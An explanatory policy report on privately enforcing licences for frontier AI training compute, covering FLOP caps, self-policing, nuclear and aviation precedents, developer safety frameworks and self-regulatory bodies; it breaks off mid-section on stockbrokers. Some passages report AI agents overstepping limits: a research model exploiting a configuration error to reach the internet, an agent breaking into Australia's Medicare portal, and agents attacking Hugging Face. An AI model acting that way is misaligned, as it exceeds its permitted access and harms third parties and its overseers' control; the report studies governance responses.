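# Private enforcement of licence conditions for frontier AI training compute

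## What a training-compute licence is and who could enforce it

A training-compute licence is official permission a company would need before training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. A related permission, the compute licence, would cover operating the large computing clusters used for such training. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed versions of both since 2023. They are concerned that "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

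Either licence would carry conditions on matters such as the size and location of the training and the testing of the model. Most proposals have a public agency enforce these conditions. Under private enforcement, someone else does at least part of that work. The candidates are the licence holder itself, its chip suppliers, its competitors acting through a common body, and paid auditors.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

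A new model begins as a structure full of random numbers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes it as having no intelligent capabilities at all at this stage. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it, and after each batch the software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. The whole process is called a training run, and the final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights in effect has the model, which is why licensing proposals discuss theft at length.

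A frontier training run needs far more arithmetic than one chip could do in its lifetime, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips work together as a single machine, called a cluster. Some developers own their clusters, but many rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast a chip or cluster performs them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Even specialists can confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based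 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the threshold in a Californian bill as 10^26 operations per second, but the bill counted total operations.

A FLOP threshold is a figure above which legal duties begin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first, at 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

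Data and algorithms matter just as much to the result of training, but computation is a better target for regulation, mostly because it is physical. Anyone can copy a dataset onto a drive, and an engineer can take an algorithm to a new job, whereas tens of thousands of chips fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Pistillo and colleagues add that training computation is a number that a developer can estimate before a run starts and others can verify afterwards. It also costs so much at the frontier that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that third parties such as cloud companies could potentially check usage without seeing a developer's secrets. This is probably the most useful property for private enforcement, because it means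 an outsider could police at least one licence condition without access to the model.

Training computation has become a weaker indicator of danger, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its performance rises with the computation it uses while answering, which a training threshold does not count. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and it almost certainly fell outside the Californian bill. They add that no finding in the research literature shows catastrophic risk beginning at 10^26 FLOP. They would rather regulate companies than models, with duties that start at a certain level of annual spending on research or computation. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October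 2026, the subject of Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would go further and license the companies.

Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation between training compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best proxy for capability measurable before a model is deployed. They would use it to select the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a compute threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look. This approach seems right, because compute can be worth inspecting even if it measures danger poorly, provided that the licence has other conditions that address danger directly.

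The dispute over which computation to count does carry over to enforcement. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which other models generate, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to generate that data belongs in the total. They ask the same about a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. Under a cap of 3×10^26 FLOP, a developer that used 2.7×10^26 in training and another 5×10^25 to generate its data would be 10% under the cap if only training counts, but about 7% over if data generation counts too. Erben and colleagues would count, by default, all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of a deployed model, and then allow specific exclusions. Any such rule leaves room for argument, and companies near the cap have a strong incentive to dispute how it applies to them.

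### Three proposals and the present law

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and detailed account of licensing for frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The least strict measure they described is self-regulation with voluntary certification, which they thought unlikely to suffice alone. A stricter option is a public authority that can investigate, fine and publicly name developers who break mandatory standards. The strictest is requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one.

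They argued for a development licence because a lot can go wrong before release. Thieves may steal a model during training, and developers often use a model internally, or with small groups of testers, well before the public sees it. They cited two American precedents: an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. But they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it might overburden the developers of 2023's models.

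Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposed licences for three stages: the cluster, the training run and the deployment. In his example, which uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres to be used for training. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in an approved centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. He also allowed for simpler designs, such as a single licence with duties at every stage, or a deployment licence that depends on how the developer conducted the training. His licence conditions were security against theft, testing at regular intervals during training and again before release, and monitoring after release.

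In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP and a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. A third licence would cover applications that developers build on a licensed model. Applicants for the training licence would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Holders of the compute licence would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.

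A hundred chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each are enough to reach 10^17 FLOP/s, but at full speed they would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many operators who could not come near the training threshold alone. There is a case for this breadth if the fear is that a developer will split one run across many small clusters, but it also means there are many licence holders to watch.

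All three proposals leave final authority with the state. ControlAI's regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. But the proposals also give private parties some of the work. ControlAI would rely on cloud companies' checks on their customers as the first means of detection. Smith observes that industry and universities have machine-learning expertise that the federal government lacks. He expects contractors to fill some of the gap, though he wants the regulator to build up its own staff in time.

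No general training licence appears to be in force anywhere in early December 2026. The European Union requires the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Erben and colleagues, but the developer does not need permission to train. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The relevant section of the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 amount to licensing in practice, but the framework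 it criticises covers access before release, not training. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will also require large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but not to seek approval for a training run. The closest proposal to a training licence in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause training above 10^25 FLOP, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports, and companies would then need government authorisation to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill remains in committee. This account may date quickly, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and sponsors are still rewriting the frontier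 AI measures that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### An invented licence

With no real licence to examine, an invented one has to do. Suppose that a government allows a developer to train one model, on five conditions:

1. The run uses at most 3×10^26 FLOP.
2. It takes place only at two data centres, which the licence names.
3. The holder protects the model's weights to a stated security standard.
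4. The holder tests the model for dangerous capabilities at set checkpoints during training, and halts the run if a result crosses a stated threshold.
5. The holder reports any serious incident within 72 hours.

Most of these conditions come from the proposals or from existing law. The named sites follow Smith's approved data centres, and the security and testing conditions follow his list. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's law, while California allows 15 days. The cap is unusual because it sets a limit the holder may not exceed, at thirty times the European figure, whereas existing thresholds determine which developers have duties.

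How big a run is that? Take chips with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about what Nvidia's H100 manages in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of the rated speed. That percentage is the utilisation. Then:

- One chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^14 FLOP each second.
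- Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7.776×10^6 seconds.
- One chip therefore performs about 3.11×10^21 FLOP in 90 days.
- The cap allows 3×10^26 ÷ 3.11×10^21, or about 96,000 chips for 90 days.

Half as many chips would reach the cap in 180 days. If better software raised utilisation to 50%, about 77,000 chips would reach it in 90 days. An inspector who correctly counts the chips at both sites therefore cannot tell whether the holder has kept to the first condition without also knowing how long the chips ran and at what utilisation.

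By the same arithmetic, each day that 96,000 chips run beyond the ninetieth adds about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 1.1% of the cap. If the holder disputes the count and keeps the chips running for the 30 days it takes to settle the dispute, the training run uses another 10^26 FLOP, which equals the threshold in the Biden order.

### Detecting, judging and punishing

Enforcing a licence condition involves three tasks: detecting a possible breach, judging whether it occurred, and punishing the licence holder or at least making it stop. Judging a breach means establishing the facts and deciding what the condition requires. The same body need not do all three tasks.

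Suppose the holder rents one of its two sites from a cloud company, and it is now day 100. The cloud company can see from its own records that all the chips are still running the holder's job, so it alerts the authorities. The holder replies that it has used only 85 days of its allowance, because its first fifteen days went into a failed start from which nothing survives in the present model. A panel from an industry body, made up of the holder's competitors, hears both sides and rules that failed starts count. The public agency then fines the holder or withdraws its licence. In this case a supplier detects the breach, competitors judge it, and the state acts only to impose the penalty. Even the penalty could be private, since the cloud company could stop serving the holder.

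The work of enforcing the other conditions divides up differently. For the capability tests, the holder's own staff might run them and an accredited auditor (a private inspector approved by a public authority) might decide whether a result crosses the threshold. Someone would also need stop power, the authority to halt a run before the parties have settled their dispute, because another 30 days of training can make a model more capable. Incident reporting is harder to enforce. If an intruder copies part of the weights and the holder keeps quiet, outsiders may hear of it only from an employee or from the intruder. Whatever the licence requires, the holder will almost certainly detect such an incident first, and the most that anyone else can do is penalise it for failing to report.

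Outsiders can check where a training run takes place more easily than they can check whether the weights are secure, which requires testing from inside. So a party well placed to enforce one condition may be unable to enforce another. A cloud company can measure how much compute a customer uses, but it has no special ability to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The parts of enforcement also depend on one another. A heavy fine does not deter breaches if they go unnoticed, and careful inspection achieves little if the only body that can act on the findings is unwilling to.

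There are four main proposals for dividing up enforcement. The first is self-policing, in which the licence holder's own staff watch for breaches, decide whether one has occurred and correct it. The second is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that the industry funds and a public agency supervises, which writes rules for its member companies and disciplines those that break them. The third relies on compute suppliers, the companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing capacity, to monitor their customers and cut off any that breach a condition. In the fourth, accredited auditors inspect licence holders, and the state judges and punishes breaches.

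## Licence holders policing themselves

During a training run, the licence holder's own staff see almost everything first. They can monitor the chips minute by minute, they know how to get the model to perform at its best in a test, and they can halt the run with a command. An outside inspector would need time to learn the holder's systems, and giving an inspector access to the weights adds another person who might steal them. These are strong practical reasons for self-policing, but the staff work for a company that wants to finish its model before its rivals finish theirs.

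### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a way of using such insiders without trusting their employer. A company writes its own rules for meeting a public goal, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. A compliance unit inside the company then enforces the rules day to day. If management overrules the unit, the unit's head must tell the regulator. The state checks on the unit and punishes the company if the unit fails. Breaking these rules is against the law, unlike breaking an ordinary code of conduct. Braithwaite found partial versions of this system already in use in aviation, mining and the drug industry, and he developed the idea further with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

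The fourth condition of the invented licence, on capability tests during training, shows how the steps would work. The holder drafts a manual to fill in the details. In it, the holder proposes a checkpoint after every 5×10^25 FLOP, which comes to six in a run that uses the whole cap, or one every 15 days on 96,000 chips. The holder also lists the tests, the number of attempts the model gets at each task, and the scores that would stop the run. The agency might object that 15 days is too long between tests late in training, when the model is most capable, and ask for weekly tests after day 60. Once the two sides agree, the agency approves the manual and the holder has to follow it.

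Suppose that at the fourth checkpoint, on day 60, the model scores too high on a test of how much it can help someone make biological weapons. The compliance unit halts the run. The chief executive believes the test is faulty, knows that a competitor is about to release a new model, and orders the engineers to carry on. The head of the unit must then report the order to the agency, which can stop the run and penalise the company. The agency could also penalise the company if the unit had skipped the test, or had run it so carelessly that the model scored too low. It could impose any of these penalties without proof that the model had harmed anyone.

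Before the run begins, the manual could also settle whether failed starts count towards the compute cap, what makes an incident serious, and when the 72-hour reporting period starts. A holder in a hurry has an incentive to reopen these questions later.

There are two reasons to think the scheme suits frontier AI better than most industries. First, the details change quickly. In 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped specifying its safety tests in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board pre-approve them was impractical. A legislature would take even longer than a board to approve new tests. Second, there are few developers at the frontier. An agency could probably handle the ten or twenty models that Erben and colleagues would single out for scrutiny, whereas it could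 hardly approve a separate manual for every factory in a country.

The agency still has a difficult job under the scheme, because it must be able to recognise a weak manual when a clever developer submits one. The head of the compliance unit has an even harder job, because they have to report the person who sets their salary.

### British nuclear sites

Britain's nuclear site licence is the closest working model of self-policing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, covering a site from design to decommissioning. Most set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. They usually require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a purpose such as keeping unauthorised people off the site (ONR, *Licence condition handbook*, 2017). Breaching a condition is a criminal offence, as stated in *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*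 by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR.

ONR's guide for inspectors explains that they check compliance with both the licence conditions and the operator's own arrangements. They judge whether the arrangements are suitable and whether the operator has put them into practice properly. An operator can therefore fail an inspection for having a poor procedure, even if it follows that procedure exactly, or for ignoring an excellent one. The operator stays responsible for safety in either case.

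Some of the assurance is internal. One standard condition requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer important safety matters to it. The committee only advises, but if management intends to reject its advice, the operator must notify ONR and give reasons. This is close to Braithwaite's rule about overruling the compliance unit. It also gives the committee some influence, because managers may be less willing to reject its advice if they have to explain the decision to a regulator.

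ONR keeps the stronger powers for itself. It can require an operator to get its consent before taking certain steps, such as restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown, and it can direct an operator to shut down a plant or process. An operator also needs ONR's approval to change any arrangement that ONR has approved. ONR can modify or withdraw its approvals and consents.

The invented licence could adopt most of this. Its third condition might require adequate arrangements to prevent unauthorised people from copying the weights, with the holder choosing the security measures and the agency judging whether they suffice. The licence could also set a consent point at 2×10^26 FLOP, where the run would stop until the agency had seen the test results and agreed to the final third. If the agency took ten days to decide, it would lengthen a 90-day run by 11%. That delay would matter in a competitive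 industry, though less than an unplanned shutdown would.

The comparison is weakest on the word "adequate". Nuclear regulators and operators can draw on decades of shared engineering practice when they argue about whether a cooling system is good enough, while AI developers have much less shared practice. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. An AI agency using the British formula would spend its early years working out what "adequate" meant, relying mainly on the developers for expertise. The British formula could itself change, because the nuclear regime is under review (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*).

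### Boeing and the FAA

In American aircraft certification, some company employees act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a delegation programme under which authorised manufacturers perform certain certification tasks on its behalf. Boeing has a separate unit for this work, which the FAA (2026) describes as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. The unit's designated employees still work for Boeing, but AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* notes that they act with FAA authority. The FAA benefits because its own inspectors can spend their time on the riskier parts of production.

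A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the delegated employees had worked under conflicts of interest and commercial pressure, and that some safety concerns they knew about had never reached the FAA. Formal independence had not been enough, because a delegated employee who raised an objection was still delaying a colleague's project.

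In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and began issuing them itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. After a door panel came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, FAA inspectors monitored assembly on site for more than a year, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

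The FAA restored Boeing's certification power in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of the aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said its inspectors would also check that Boeing employees could report safety issues without fear of retribution. Over eight months, the agency found that production quality was comparable in the weeks when it issued the certificates and the weeks when Boeing did. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects and audits the production lines.

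Alternating weeks were a good way to test a self-policing company, because if Boeing's staff had been passing faulty aircraft, the FAA's weeks should have turned up more faults. But Boeing knew throughout that it was on probation. The certificates also cover individual aircraft leaving the factory, and Airways notes that the decision does not concern design approval. The crashes arose largely from a design fault in software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Eight months of good final inspections are therefore weak evidence of how delegated staff would behave in an argument over design. Deciding whether a half-trained model is dangerous seems much more like that argument, because it calls for judgement under uncertainty and the answer could set the whole project back.

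Even so, the FAA could withdraw Boeing's power to issue certificates because FAA staff could issue them instead, and Boeing could go on delivering aircraft. If an AI agency relied entirely on a holder's own testers and lost confidence in them, it could only halt the run or keep accepting their results, and officials would be tempted to keep accepting them. Smith's recommendation that the regulator build up its own expert staff therefore matters at least as much under self-policing as under direct inspection.

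### Safety frameworks that a developer can rewrite

AI developers already police themselves to some extent through published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they plan to respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, is one of the oldest. Its first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. As written, this commitment was close to the fourth condition of the invented licence. Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

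Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development when it is clearly in the lead, or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures of its own. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

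The argument has some merit for a company acting alone, but much less against a licence condition. A condition would bind every developer in the country at once, so a company that paused would not fall behind domestic rivals, though it could still fall behind foreign ones. Competitive pressure makes voluntary pledges unreliable, which is a reason to prefer a rule that no single company can withdraw.

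Anthropic also defines "highly capable", the threshold at which it would have to slow down, and it revised that definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is met if overall progress in AI has doubled in speed, or soon will, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. It would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it by as much. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement and has proved hard to define, which may well be right. A few months after the July revision, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over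 safety concerns*. This estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it measures something narrower.

Smaller revisions follow the same pattern. In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of its own rules in the first year. It completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the second problem, so the disclosure has some value and supports the view that insiders are the best detectors. Anthropic then extended the three-month interval to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights.

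Each change may have been sensible, and a regulator could have agreed to all of them. Under enforced self-regulation, though, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone outside the company first, and the old rule would have stayed in force until it did. As things stand, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions on training and release, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. Staff can take a complaint to another executive instead, and Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. No one in this arrangement has to tell a public authority when management overrules a safety objection.

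Giving a framework legal force without requiring the regulator's approval can also backfire. California's law obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so every promise in that document carries some legal risk. Anthropic meets such requirements in a document separate from its main policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that this second document is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes some of Calvin's wider criticisms. But a company that may be penalised for breaking its own rules has good reason to write undemanding ones. Braithwaite's second step, in which the regulator approves the rules, is meant to prevent this.

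### Voluntary pauses

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-policing is that OpenAI paused training when nobody could force it to. In September 2026, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A public agency would have struggled to organise such a test.

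OpenAI alone also decided when the repairs were good enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event. The public had no opportunity to object that the restart was premature. Under the invented licence, the run would have stayed off until the agency consented, as a British reactor can need ONR's consent to start up again. Requiring consent is only reasonable if the agency can judge the repairs in days, because a delay of months would give licence holders a reason to hide their next escape.

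Anthropic's pause was more deliberate, since no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches human intentions). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the company will recover some of the lost time.

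The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution. However, Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, and the company could have cancelled it a week later. Under a licence, Anthropic would have to meet the higher security standard before training began, and the agency would decide whether it had done so by January. Amodei himself seems unwilling to rely on voluntary restraint, since the same essay proposes giving regulators the power to block a company from training a model or using it internally.

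### The Medicare breach

Self-policing did worst at reporting in 2026. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs carried out after the company's agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

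OpenAI apparently did not know for 54 days what its agent had done, and then knew for another 29 days without telling the Australians. Under a 72-hour deadline running from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, so its email would have been at least 26 days late. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, so a licence would also need a separate duty to monitor what models do during training and testing. OpenAI has since begun such monitoring in real time, and it told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

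Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That instinct is natural, so a deadline has to be short and allow for incomplete reports. Kwon also said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and would support mandatory disclosure.

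Even a mandatory rule could have failed here if OpenAI had been free to interpret it. The fifth condition of the invented licence covers "any serious incident", and Services Australia's staff at first rated the breach as low in impact, so OpenAI could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report. An approved manual could prevent this by listing any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers as serious, whatever the model took. It could also name the office that must receive the report, since in Australia the news took nine days to get from the tip-off address to the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute.

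Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. In October it was still searching for further incidents, across about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By then it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Only OpenAI could search those records, and a less scrupulous developer could have skipped the search to save money. If a licence punished late reports but did not require such searches, a company that searched would be at greater risk of punishment than one that did not.

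## Licence holders policing one another

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors had never made one. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is meant to solve that problem with rules that bind every frontier developer. In April, Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an SRO for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

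His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American stockbrokers. A brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It writes rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud, examines the firms, and can fine brokers or permanently bar them from the business. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

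Part of the appeal of a private body is that it can change its rules quickly. Major changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval first, but minor ones take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would let an AI body update its safety tests the way FINRA makes minor changes, which would suit tests that change as often as Anthropic's. He also expects a private body to pay a good engineer about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow a government agency to do.

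Under this model, the SRO's own employees usually do the inspecting. Competitors elect part of its board, lend experts to the committees that draft its rules, and fund it. The model's success therefore depends on whether an industry will tolerate inspectors who are strict with its members.

### Four plans for AI

Three more plans appeared by the middle of July. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in June. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Hassabis, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, so two of the four plans come from one company. Three days later, Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. At the end of July, Thomas (2026) expanded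 and revised his own plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. For example, he had first wanted a board seat for every member company and fees from developers, but now preferred elected seats and a levy on companies that provide computing power.

| | Thomas (July version) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent-linked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP or more | The same figure at first, then a test of capability | Companies whose models reach set benchmark scores | Not reported |
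| Board | Independent majority of two or three seats | Mix of independent and industry members | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on compute providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Inspectors | The SRO's enforcement staff | Outside audit firms, once a year | The body's own testers, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear |
| After a finding | Settlement talks, then adjudication and appeals | The company can fix the problem before the auditor completes a confidential report | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Unclear |

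The independent majority in Hassabis's column comes from an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, because his essay does not specify the balance of the board.

Only Thomas's plan clearly covers a training run in progress. His inspectors would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer meant to use it only internally. Under Google's plan, each developer would attest before a major release that it had followed its own published safety framework. The framework would have to cover the security of unreleased weights, much like the third condition of the invented licence, but Google proposes no limit on the size or location of a run. Hassabis's tests would take place in the last 30 days before release. He says the body could also coordinate a slowdown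 in development if the situation became serious enough. That is a much greater power than any other in his plan, and he does not explain who would decide to use it or how anyone would check compliance.

The membership rules also leave a gap, because a newcomer could complete most of its first large training run before it had to join. Until that run is well advanced, it has no model trained on 10^26 FLOP and no benchmark scores. Thomas would let the supervisor designate members case by case, but he intends this for companies that arrange their affairs to evade the rules. A training licence would close the gap if every applicant had to join the SRO before starting.

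Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be operating before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. On 29 September the White House and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by board committees, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). There has been little public sign of the Bessent plan since then. Thomas considers a statute essential for compulsory membership, but the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. As a stopgap, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that federal agencies buy only from companies that follow its standards. A developer could still leave such an agreement if it was willing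 to lose government customers.

### One breach, step by step

Suppose the holder of the invented licence has fallen behind schedule. On day 60 of its run it starts using 12,000 chips at a third data centre, although the licence names only two. Under Thomas's July plan, the case might go as follows:

1. **Examination.** On day 70 the SRO's enforcement staff find the extra site in the holder's records and report a possible breach. These staff work separately from the technical staff who design safety tests.
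2. **Settlement.** The holder replies that the chips are only generating synthetic data, and that the licence restricts where it may train. The two sides look for a remedy. The holder might move the work to a named site and accept closer monitoring.
3. **Adjudication.** If the talks fail, a formal hearing decides whether generating data counts as part of the run.
4. **Appeals.** The loser can go to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

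The self-regulatory organisation would impose lighter sanctions itself, such as extra tests. The supervisor could bring its own case at any point, and would normally handle breaches that warranted a large fine.

Thomas sets no time limit for any of these stages. If the settlement talks last two weeks, they end on day 84, six days before the run does, and the hearing would begin after the holder had finished training. By day 90 the third site has performed 12,000 × 30 × 3.456×10^19, or about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold for an entire model. Delay is much less of a problem for release, because the SRO can keep a model off the market during the dispute. The suspensions Thomas describes apply to models already released, so his plan would still provide no power to stop a training run.

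If the case reached the board, the holder's competitors would have mixed motives. A strict ruling would delay a rival, but it would also set a precedent for their own next training run. Thomas expects competitors to be keen to see their rivals scrutinised. He argues that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some member will always gain from its enforcement. Four older industries offer evidence on whether he is right.

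### Stockbrokers

In the early 1990s the members of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), readily punished one another, but for the wrong things. NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and made their money from the spread, the gap between the price at which they bought a share and the higher price at which they sold it. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that, for 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. Their spreads were therefore at least a quarter of a dollar, when they could have been an eighth. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid at least $250 in spread instead of $125.

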